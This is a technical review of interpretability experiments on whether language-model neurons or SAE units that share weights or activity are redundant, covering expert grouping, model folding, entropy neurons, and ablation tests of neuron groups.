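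The experiment compared two ways of grouping neurons into "experts" in T5-Large, a 700-million-parameter model. One method clustered neurons by their input weights. The other built a graph linking neurons that were active on the same training inputs, weighted each link by the product of the two neurons' activations, and divided the graph so that strongly linked neurons stayed together. A small trained network then chose which experts to run, up to 20% of each layer's neurons. The table gives the accuracy on three tasks.

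| Grouping | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all neurons run) | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Input weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

Both groupings beat random groups by between 1.3 and 4 points and performed almost equally well. Random groups also did well, because the experiment allowed many more neurons than most inputs activate. On 90% of inputs, fewer than 5% of T5-Large's neurons are active. When Zhang and colleagues chose the experts using the true activations, even random groups reached 80.0% on reading comprehension.

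The groupings differed more under a cruder rule for choosing experts, which scored each expert by how well the input aligned with the input weights of one random member. Reading comprehension then fell to 54.7% with co-activation groups, 41.8% with input-weight groups and 29.2% with random ones. One member apparently represented the rest of its group better when Zhang and colleagues had grouped neurons by co-activation. This fits the earlier point that neurons can be active together without similar input weights. But the co-activation graph also gives more weight to neurons that are often active, so it may have put the most active neurons into a few experts that are useful on almost any input. In a smaller T5 model, some experts were selected for over 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%.

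*Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) extends the input-weight grouping to gated neurons by clustering only the gate's weights.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested whether neurons clustered by their input weights also tend to matter for the same subject. They used the image classifier ViT and the language model Mistral 7B. To find the neurons for a subject, such as biology, they compared each neuron's average activation on that subject with its average on general material. Removing the chosen neurons had to lower accuracy on the subject by a set amount, which was 20% for Mistral. They then counted how many of these neurons fell into each cluster.

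In both models, the subject neurons were more concentrated in a few clusters than in an untrained copy of the model. The concentration was strongest in ViT's early layers and in Mistral's early and late layers. It was weaker in Mistral's middle layers, so similar input weights are weaker evidence of shared subject matter there.

Neither study tests redundancy. Neurons in the same expert are computed in parallel and can write entirely different outputs, and two neurons that matter for biology may each contribute something the other doesn't. The results support the narrower conclusion that input weights can be used, without any data, to predict fairly well which neurons are active together. Neither study used output weights to group neurons.

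### Matching neurons between two networks

In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa compared weights and activations as ways of matching neurons across separately trained networks. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another. Averaging the two networks' weights directly would combine unrelated neurons and ruin the result, so Ainsworth and colleagues first reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

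Activation matching chooses the one-to-one pairing of neurons whose activations agree best over the training data. Weight matching chooses the pairing with the most similar incoming and outgoing weights. Since reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, weight matching revisits the layers until the pairing stops improving.

The test is whether the loss rises along the straight line between the two networks' weights, whose midpoint is their average. Weight matching and activation matching performed similarly across image datasets, even though weight matching used no data and was orders of magnitude faster. On handwritten digits, both removed the rise in loss, though activation matching did slightly worse. On ImageNet, which is much harder, matching reduced the rise by 67% but did not remove it. Wider networks were easier to average.

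This is good evidence that weights and activations often produce equally useful pairings. It is weaker evidence about any particular pair, because the score measures the whole network. Two pairings could disagree about hundreds of neurons and still produce averaged networks that score equally well. The weights used for matching also include both the input and output weights of each neuron, so the experiment doesn't show how well output-weight similarity would work alone.

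### Model folding

*Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress* (Wang, Šikić and colleagues, 2025) adapts weight matching to find similar neurons inside a single network. Its method, model folding, joins each neuron's input and output weights into one list, clusters the lists with k-means and replaces each cluster with its average.

Averaging neurons that are only partly alike weakens their response. If N units each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of E, their average has a variance of

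(1 + (N − 1)E) / N

If four units have an average correlation of 0.6, their mean has 0.7 times the variance of a single unit. Folding can correct for this by multiplying the merged output by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. Wang and colleagues do this without data by estimating the average correlation, E, from the cosines between input weights, which assumes that the layer's inputs are uncorrelated with one another. In ResNet18, an image classifier, this kept the variance close to what a correction based on real data achieved.

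A ResNet18 with 70% of its weights removed by folding, which merges similar neurons, was still over 80% accurate on a dataset with ten classes. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the neurons with the smallest weights, left the network barely better than guessing. In *Cut Less, Fold More*, Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on over 1,000 trained networks, mostly image classifiers, and folding usually did better. Its advantage was largest when they removed many neurons, but it sometimes disappeared or reversed, for instance at very high learning rates.

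These wins don't prove that the networks contain duplicates, because folding can change the weights less than pruning does even when the neurons are dissimilar. Saukh and colleagues prove that for any choice of neurons to prune, there is a way of folding that keeps one more neuron and changes the weights no more than pruning does. Pruning in effect replaces the removed weight vectors with zero. Folding can replace all of them with their average, and no single vector has a smaller total squared distance to them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Replacing both with zero gives a squared error of 2, while replacing both with their average, (0.5, 0.5), gives 1. Beating magnitude pruning is therefore weak evidence of redundancy. Folding random groups would be a more informative comparison.

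Saukh and colleagues also trained 18 small language models with 60 million parameters each and compressed only their MLP layers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they removed 20% of each layer's neurons, folding gave a lower perplexity than pruning in 16 of the 18 models. But in the model with the lowest initial perplexity, folding still raised it from 29.3 to 44.3, while pruning raised it to 51.5. The absolute increase from folding is more revealing than the comparison with pruning. If a fifth of the neurons had been near-copies of others, folding them should have raised perplexity very little. The result agrees with the surveys, which found few close duplicates in GPT2.

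Folding also reduced performance in a larger model. Wang and colleagues used it to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B, choosing by hand which layers to compress most. Perplexity rose from 5.7 to 13.3, and average accuracy on four question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 65.6% to 50.2%. All five of the data-based compression methods they list had higher average accuracy, between 54.3% and 63.0%, though they describe the folded model as only very slightly worse. Those methods mostly delete parts of the model and do not look for similar neurons. Compression may therefore depend more on knowing which parts of the model are used on the data than on finding neurons that look alike.

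### Other reasons a merge can succeed

A merge that adds almost no error does not prove that the neurons were redundant, because they may have been unimportant. In the merging formula, the error shrinks as the neuron's variance or the length of its output vector shrinks, whatever the correlation. A neuron that hardly ever activates can therefore be merged with any other neuron with little error.

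K-means makes this problem worse because it compares distances rather than angles. Two perpendicular vectors of length 0.1 are 0.14 apart, while two vectors of length 2 with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.28 apart, so k-means would merge the weak, unrelated pair before the near-duplicates. Folding may therefore be partly a form of pruning.

Average loss is also a poor measure of damage to rare features. Suppose a merge destroys the only neuron for a feature that is present on one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, which is a severe failure. The average loss rises by only 0.0005 and a perplexity of 30 becomes 30.015, a change nobody would notice in a table of results. Ainsworth and colleagues ask whether merging makes networks forget rare examples, and recommend auditing merged models for it. The concern is greater for near-duplicates if their differences lie in rare features,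 as the rare-feature explanation holds.

Later adjustments can also repair a bad merge. *Taxonomy and Evaluation of Structured Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compressed ResNet18 in two ways, one using data to choose the approximation and the other using only the weights. The first was much more accurate before fine-tuning, but the difference was negligible afterward. *On Information Geometry and Iterative Optimization in Model Compression* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning largely made up for a cruder approximation in the MLP layers of an image transformer. Both used low-rank approximation, which simplifies whole weight matrices instead of merging neurons, but retraining could repair a bad merge too. Retraining does not always erase the differences between methods. In the experiments by Saukh and colleagues, folded image classifiers still outperformed pruned ones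 after five rounds of fine-tuning.

None of the methods above grouped neurons by output cosine alone. An engineer could test this criterion by merging three sets of pairs: one with high output cosine, one with high activation correlation, and one chosen at random. The sets would need similar variances and output lengths, and the same adjustments after merging. She should measure the loss before any retraining, both overall and on the tokens where the two neurons of a pair disagreed most. To tell redundant pairs from unimportant ones, she would also have to delete both neurons of a pair.

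## Ablation tests of weight similarity

Merging changes what activates a neuron, what it writes or both, so merging experiments can't isolate the effect of the output direction. Ablation and steering are more direct tests. Steering increases a unit's output or adds its output vector manually. If a unit's output direction determines what it does, units with similar directions should have similar effects.

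Few experiments compare two neurons in this way. Most compare one unit with a target direction or feature that the researcher wants to influence, and many use SAE units instead of neurons. These experiments can show whether cosine similarity predicts a unit's influence on the target, but not whether two units could replace each other.

### Two neurons with opposite output vectors

One experiment does compare two neurons, the pair in GPT2-medium with an output cosine of −0.886. Gurnee and colleagues found one of them, in the last layer, while examining neurons with large weights. It had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its direct effect on token scores was the most uniform of any neuron. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output probabilities, so the neuron seemed to have almost no direct effect on them. Its partner, one layer earlier, also has large weights.

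Both neurons act through the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding is applied. Suppose a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The vector has no direct effect on the logits, but it makes the residual stream larger, so the division shrinks everything else. If the top token's logit is 4 higher than that of the only other likely token, its probability is 98%. Doubling the size of the stream reduces the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%, without changing which token is more likely.

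Gurnee and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at a range of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Increasing the last-layer neuron's activation made predictions less certain (raised their entropy) and raised the normalisation's divisor, while increasing its partner's activation had the opposite effects. GPT2-small has a similar pair with stronger effects.

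The negative cosine alone does not guarantee opposite effects. If the residual stream is h and a neuron adds aw, the squared size becomes

‖h‖² + 2a(h · w) + a²‖w‖²

The last term is positive whichever way w points. If h had no component along w, both neurons would make the stream larger and the prediction less certain. They have opposite effects only when h has a component along w, which one neuron lengthens and the other shortens. This might explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw the entropy fall when they increased the last-layer neuron's activation.

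Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, compared single neurons with the set of directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. In GPT2-small these make up about 12 of the 768 dimensions. They set each neuron's activation to its mean and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect, but no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The larger the share of a neuron's output vector in the near-zero directions, the more of its effect went through normalisation. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

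*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a further test on versions of GPT2 retrained to work without layer normalisation. Ablating the three strongest neurons of this type changed the loss substantially in the original GPT2-medium but hardly at all in the retrained version. The effect of an output vector therefore depends on how the rest of the network processes it. Two neurons could also write perpendicular vectors within the ignored directions, giving an output cosine of 0, and still both make predictions less certain.

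None of these experiments removed both neurons of the −0.886 pair together, so they don't show whether the model relies on the two as opposing controls.

### Selecting neurons by where they write

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used output direction to choose which neurons to ablate. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts the result, 14, to February.

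The researchers compared each neuron with a target subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream that holds the sum. They used training to find directions that pass a swapping test, in which copying only that part of the state from one prompt into another should change the answer accordingly. For ordinary addition, a 16-dimensional subspace just after the MLP in layer 18 passed 96.6% of the time. This shows that the target affects the answer and does not merely correlate with the sum.

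They then scored every neuron in layer 18 by the share of its output vector's length that lies in the subspace:

ω = ‖Pw‖ / ‖w‖

where P projects a vector onto the subspace. A random direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4. The table gives the model's accuracy (in %) after different interventions on the layer.

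| Task | Intact | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.0 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 20.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 14.6 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 16.3 |

This is strong evidence that output weights can identify the neurons that matter for a task, provided the target has passed a causal test. Removing the other 99.8% of the layer lowered the score on addition by only 8 points. Most of the resulting errors were on sums of large numbers, so the cutoff, which Feucht and colleagues chose by eye, probably missed some relevant neurons.

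The 28 neurons fall into groups by the period with which their average activation rises and falls as the sum increases. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds similarly to sums of 6, 16 and 26. For each period, the model represents sums as points on a circle in a plane (a "Fourier" representation), and each neuron writes to the plane for its own period. Clustering the output vectors by absolute cosine produced the same groups as the activation patterns. Output similarity and activation similarity therefore agree here, unlike in the digit classifiers, but only about which period a neuron has.

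Neurons in the same group are not duplicates. With period 5, a sum of 22 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to an angle of 144° and the coordinates (−0.81, 0.59). Two neurons with perpendicular output vectors could supply one coordinate each, and the model would need both. The period-5 neurons are complementary because they write in several directions within the plane, and their contributions add up to a vector at roughly the right angle. However, Feucht and colleagues did not test these neurons by removing them one at a time, whereas Shilov and colleagues did so with the neurons behind "an".

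The two neurons with period 2 show that neurons with nearly identical output weights can have opposite effects. Their output vectors have a cosine of 0.997 within the target subspace, but they push the state in opposite directions because one of them always has a negative activation. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Setting both to zero moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

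A target that only looks meaningful is less reliable. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) tests directions rather than neurons, measuring how much of the causal effect lies in the directions most aligned with the Fourier planes. Those directions accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only a minority of it in Gemma 4 12B. Steering along the planes made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama and in about 5%, which is near chance, in Gemma.

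*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for SAE units, which it compared with the direction used by a linear probe. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 units best aligned with it changed behaviour on 6.8%, against 0.7% for random units. The figure rose to 12.1% when the 16 units were chosen for both alignment and a large gradient, meaning that small changes in them have a large effect on the output. Choosing by alignment alone therefore missed units that had more influence on the model's behaviour.

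### High precision and low recall

Droste and colleagues measured how many causal links between SAE units in Pythia-160M a search would miss if it compared units with a target unit by cosine. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. They then looked for triples in which a "state" unit from before layer 8 and an "update" unit from its MLP together predict a "target" unit after the layer.

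To test a triple, they took the tokens on which the state and update units were both active, removed the update unit's contribution, and measured the change in the target unit's activation. They called an effect strong if the activation rose or fell by at least two of the target's standard deviations. The table shows how well the cosine between the update unit's decoder and the target's decoder identifies strong effects. The last column is calculated from their counts.

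| Update-target cosine | Triples | Strong effects | Share that are strong | Share of all strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

A search with a cutoff of 0.7 selects mostly triples with strong effects, but it finds only a small share of all strong effects. Including triples in which the state unit has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target finds few more, because both cosines were below 0.7 in 88.0% of strong effects and below 0.4 in 62.1%.

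A unit can have a large effect on a target that is close to its activation threshold, even if the unit's update has a low cosine with the target's encoder direction. Suppose the target activates when its encoder's reading exceeds 10, and the reading is 9.5 without the unit's update. An update of length 5 with a cosine of 0.2 adds 1, which raises the reading to 10.5 and activates the target. Removing the update switches the target off, although the update supplied less than a tenth of the reading.

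The definition of a strong effect may understate recall. A rarely active unit has a small standard deviation if the calculation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests. For example, a unit with an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000 and zero elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of 0.63, or 6% of its activation, would then count as strong. The figures also cover only triples that survived several rounds of filtering. Many triples can share the same update and target units, so they are not independent tests of the cosine.

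The recall problem was smaller in Gemma-3-4B, where both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of strong effects. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples in that model, so that percentage is not an estimate for the whole model. When they instead ranked triples by update-target cosine, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the strong effects they had found.

These experiments test whether one unit influences another, not whether two units are redundant. A high update-target cosine means that the update unit writes what the target unit represents.

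*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares one influential SAE unit in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B with units in other layers, then steers with the unit in each layer whose decoder vector is most similar. Both cosine similarity and the steering effect tended to fall with distance from layer 28. This fits the idea that similar vectors have similar effects, but distance between layers could have reduced both independently.

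### Matching decoders that never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared SAE units with the exactly known features of a toy network. The network compressed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the compressed vectors, then matched each feature with the unit whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it.

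For each match, Bal presented the feature alone, set the unit to zero, and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio, the ablation specificity, is high when removing the unit mainly affects its own feature. Across both SAEs, cosine and the logarithm of specificity had a correlation of 0.657, so cosine accounted for about 43% of the variance. In a later run limited to units that fired, with about 20 matches per SAE, the correlation was 0.859 for the good SAE but only 0.471 for the poor one, which needed checking more.

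Some units had no ablation effect because they never fired when their feature was present. Bal reports in the abstract that such units made up as much as 77% of the poor SAE's matches with a cosine of at least 0.90. But that figure is 17 of all 22 matches, and in the detailed results Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above 0.90. The later run gives a more useful estimate. Among matches above the cutoff, 3 of 18 in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one never fired when their feature was present.

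In the good SAE, both failures involved features that the toy network represented in opposite directions. One unit's decoder lay almost exactly along the line shared by features 1 and 8, so its absolute cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997. But the unit fired on every example of feature 1 and never on feature 8, because its activation could not be negative. Keeping the cosine's sign would have exposed the problem. In the poor SAE, a unit could also fail to fire because the encoder keeps only the few strongest units on each input, and other units were repeatedly stronger.

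Removing the silent unit had no effect on feature 8, but forcing the unit's activation to a negative value raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. The decoder direction correctly predicted the effect of writing along it, but not the unit's contribution in normal operation.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT2-small, using 83 concepts and estimating each concept's direction from example prompts. Only seven concepts had a match above a looser cutoff of 0.5, and one of the seven matching units never fired. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for real models.

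Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, compared decoder similarity and activation correlation as predictors of a steering effect. They selected SAE units associated with safety-related prompts and measured how much of each unit's decoder vector they had to add to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Units with closer neighbours in the same dictionary generally needed less steering. The rank correlation between the average cosine to the 50 nearest neighbours and the amount needed was −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, −0.288 in the corresponding layer of Gemma-2-2B, and weaker still in Llama-3.1-8B.

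Khan and colleagues suggest that adding one vector also moves the state along its neighbours' directions, which helps if the neighbours also promote refusal. Activation correlation added no reliable information, but this was a poor test of it because they used only 99 prompts, on which many units never fired. Like Bal's steering result, the experiment shows the effect of adding a direction, not the effect of removing the unit.

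### Splitting one neuron into parts

All of these comparisons treat a unit's output vector as a whole. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weights of single neurons into components they call vocabulary channels. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text. It starts from the scores a weight vector gives to every token in the vocabulary, and rotates the vector until a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near the average. A penalty keeps the result close to the original vector. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times for each vector.

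Avrahamy and colleagues tested the components on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To test the input side, they removed one component from a neuron's gate vector. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on inputs that matched the component and hardly changed on other inputs. One neuron can therefore have several triggers that a researcher can disable separately.

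For the output weights, the researchers removed a component from a neuron's output vector, then inserted the altered vector into a prompt designed to make the model name what the vector represents. Tokens belonging to the removed component became 87 to 90% less frequent in the model's answers. Tokens belonging to the neuron's other components became 14 to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. This shows that the parts of an output vector can be separated, though the test measures how the model describes an isolated vector, not how the neuron affects ordinary predictions.

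Avrahamy and colleagues did not compare pairs of neurons, so any conclusion about pairs is an inference. If an output vector has many separable components, two neurons can share one of them exactly and still have a low output cosine, as in the earlier example of neurons that share one feature out of five. For example, the period-2 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have a cosine of 0.997 within the target subspace, but a neuron passes the cutoff if its projection onto that subspace is only 0.4 times as long as its full output vector. If both neurons were at the cutoff and the rest of their output vectors were perpendicular, their full output cosine would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.997, or about 0.16.

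A researcher could look for such pairs by comparing components instead of whole output vectors, then test a match by removing only the shared component from both neurons. The comparison would need random pairs of neurons as a baseline, because ROTATE favours directions that single out a few tokens and might find similar directions in unrelated neurons. A neuron writes all its output components whatever activates it, so even with a genuine match, one neuron could back up the other only on inputs that activate both.

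## Ablation tests of neurons that are active together

To find out whether two neurons can stand in for each other, a researcher has to remove each one alone and then both together. Let D(i) be the damage from removing neuron i, such as the KL divergence from the intact model, and D(i, j) the damage from removing both. The pair's interaction is

I(i, j) = D(i, j) − D(i) − D(j)

The table shows the interaction for five idealised pairs, with damage in arbitrary units.

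| Relationship | D(i) | D(j) | D(i, j) | I(i, j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds its own share | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| They cancel each other | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either neuron of a redundant pair on its own has no measured effect, which is also the result for two neurons that do nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares redundant components to the inputs of an OR gate, which stays on if either input is on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that disrupting inputs one at a time cannot find all the inputs of an OR gate. Starting with both inputs disrupted and restoring one at a time can find them all, because either input is enough to restore the output.

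The complementary "York" neurons are never active together, so their interaction is zero on every prompt, although each one matters. The interaction therefore distinguishes them from a redundant pair, which output cosine cannot do.

Some papers use the word "redundancy" for the opposite result. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that, in a model trained on single-cell data, removing three units together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects in 94.1% of the cases it counted. By the formula above, this is a negative interaction, which means that the units' effects overlap, not that one unit compensates for the loss of another.

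### The scale matters

The size of an interaction also depends on how damage is measured. Removing both duplicate "York" neurons lowers that token's lead by exactly the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so the interaction in points is zero. In KL divergence, the interaction is 0.125 − 0.005 − 0.005 = 0.115, entirely because probabilities saturate when one token is far ahead.

Even without that saturation, KL divergence tends to give positive interactions for neurons that push the same way. If removing a neuron changes the token scores by a small vector δ, the divergence is approximately

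½ δᵀFδ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the matrix that appeared in the loss Hessian of the digit classifiers. If the two neurons' effects on the scores simply add up, then

I(i, j) ≈ δᵢᵀFδⱼ

For a neuron that acts directly on the scores, δ is its activation times its output vector's effect on those scores. The interaction is then related to effective interference. It is large when two neurons are active on the same prompts and their output vectors change the probabilities in similar ways.

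Ablating two neurons with identical small effects produces four times the KL divergence of ablating one, because the divergence grows with the square of the change in the output. A positive interaction, where the joint divergence exceeds the sum of the two single divergences, is therefore weak evidence that one neuron compensates when the other is ablated. A joint divergence far above four times the single divergence is better evidence, and in the "York" example it is more than twenty times.

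### Searching for neurons that matter together

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form over 100 billion pairs, too many to test. Shilov and colleagues narrowed the search by finding neurons that often influence the same predictions. They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and half from Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, plus about half a million prompts from smaller sources.

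1. *Attribution.* For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the model's top prediction by multiplying its activation by a gradient, the rate at which the prediction's log-probability changes with that activation. They ignored the sign and kept the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. *Co-occurrence.* They linked two neurons if both made this list on at least five of the same prompts, and if that count was at least eight standard deviations above what their separate frequencies would produce.
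3. *Clustering.* The Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into densely linked groups, sorted the neurons into "communities". They ran it at six levels of fineness, removed 17 neurons that were influential on more than 20% of prompts ("always on" neurons), and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. *Ablation.* They tested the communities on a further ten million prompts.

Because of the correction in step 2, neurons that make the list more often need more shared prompts to get a link. Two unrelated neurons that each make the list on 1% of ten million prompts will share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. A pair listed this often needs roughly 1,250 shared prompts to get a link. If each neuron makes the list on only 1,000 prompts, an unrelated pair should share 0.1 on average, so five shared prompts are enough.

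A community had to pass three tests on a prompt, all within the same set of layers. Setting its neurons to zero had to change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7 (necessity). Zeroing every other MLP neuron in those layers except the always-on ones had to keep the divergence at 0.2 or less (sufficiency). Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones had to raise the divergence to at least 0.7, because otherwise any group would count as sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction.

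Some community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, some community still passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of the prompts. A community that passes explains only part of the prediction, namely the contribution of the layers where it passes.

Shilov and colleagues compare the 10.3% with about 3% for random groups, but the 3% comes from a smaller run with one million prompts. In that run, the real communities covered 9.94% of prompts, and communities with their members shuffled within each layer covered 2.91%. Shuffled communities probably pass because some neurons are sufficient by themselves in a layer, whichever group they are in.

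### Influence is not activation

Two neurons that are often influential together need not have correlated activations. The gradient for neuron j is the dot product of its output vector with another vector, G, which records how the log-probability responds to changes in the residual stream after that layer. The attribution score is therefore

|aⱼ (wⱼ · G)|

The score depends on both what activates the neuron and what it writes. Two neurons can have an activation correlation near 1 and never be influential together, if one of them writes in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. Two neurons that are influential together can also have dissimilar output vectors, since two perpendicular vectors can both have a large component along G. Because the score ignores signs, one of these neurons may support the prediction while the other opposes it.

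In the smaller run, Shilov and colleagues also built communities from activations alone, choosing the five most active neurons in each layer. These covered 2.72% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities. Standardising each neuron's activation first gave 2.53%, and multiplying activations by the length of the output vector gave 2.74%. Using the gradient without the activation gave a much higher 6.31%.

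This is evidence against grouping neurons by shared peaks in activation, at least for finding small groups that carry a prediction. It does not test activation correlation, which uses every token rather than only the five largest of 14,336 activations in a layer. Shilov and colleagues report neither activation correlations nor output cosines for the members of their communities. They suggest that some communities may reinforce one or two shared directions across several layers, which output cosines could check. Attribution on addition prompts recovered 17 of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by output weights, so the two methods have some overlap.

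### The neurons behind "an"

The six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" form one such community, with one neuron in each of six layers. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six plus four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave 3.15, which is lower than the result of removing the six alone, so the other neurons in those layers apparently make the prediction worse when the six are missing.

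Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed its tests, each time keeping only that subset and the always-on neurons. In the table, L14:11888 means neuron 11888 in layer 14.

| Community neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
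| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| All except L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing L14:11888 and L5:3846 together causes damage of 0.59 above the starting level of 0.06, while removing either one alone causes at most 0.01. Their interaction is therefore between 0.57 and 0.59. If the two individual effects simply added up in the scores, the joint damage would be around 0.04, so this pair shows real redundancy.

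The choice of neurons matters more than the number. Removing L14:11888 together with the neurons in layers 2, 8 and 13 raises the divergence only to about 0.2, because L5:3846 and L12:14182 can largely compensate. Removing just L14:11888 and L5:3846 raises it more. A pairwise test can therefore miss redundancy in a larger group, since two neurons might have an interaction near zero because a third compensates for the loss of both.

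Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". Like the "York" neurons, the six neurons could each add separately to the scores, with the prediction changing only after several are removed. Measuring the interaction in scores as well as KL divergence would show how much of it comes from saturation.

Another community, with seven neurons in four layers, helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing neuron L23:6134 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six cannot compensate for its loss. Both communities came from the same search and passed the same tests. We therefore can't tell whether neurons can replace each other just from the fact that they often influence the same predictions.

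### Separate subsets that each change the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that two groups of neurons with no neuron in common are not necessarily redundant, even if each can change a model's answer. The experiments used questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba.

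For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Yavuz measured damage as how far the model's score for "Scar" fell relative to its score for "Simba". Replacing all 12 neurons reversed the preference for 28 of 32 questions across three small models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

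Of the 28 questions where the preference switched, 17 had two subsets of neurons, with none in common, that could each cause the switch when ablated. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a measurable interaction, but such subsets can exist without any. Suppose "Scar" leads by 3 points and four neurons each contribute 2 points in its favor. Ablating any two changes the answer, but their effects add, so every interaction is zero. Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 points and for 4 of 13 with a larger one, although Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data.

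This does not conflict with the strong interactions behind "an", because Yavuz measured scores and Shilov and colleagues measured KL divergence. Yavuz also chose neurons mainly for their individual effects, which would exclude a backup neuron that has no effect until another neuron is ablated.

### Groups built from activity

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing activation correlation. They linked SAE units in neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2B when the units' activations across the tokens of a prompt correlated above 0.9. After removing units that are active on more than 1% of general text, they treated each connected set as a group. They selected the groups for each concept or relation partly by hand, using the effects of ablation.

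Some groups corresponded to a country and others to a relation, such as "capital of". The model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% when asked for the capital of China. When Deng and colleagues set the China group to zero, the top prediction became another country's capital, "Madrid", at 39%.

They also steered the model by removing one group and amplifying another, for instance to replace China with Nigeria. The table shows how often the model gave the answer for the new country, relation or both, compared with using only the most influential unit for each.

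| Change | Whole groups | Single units |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
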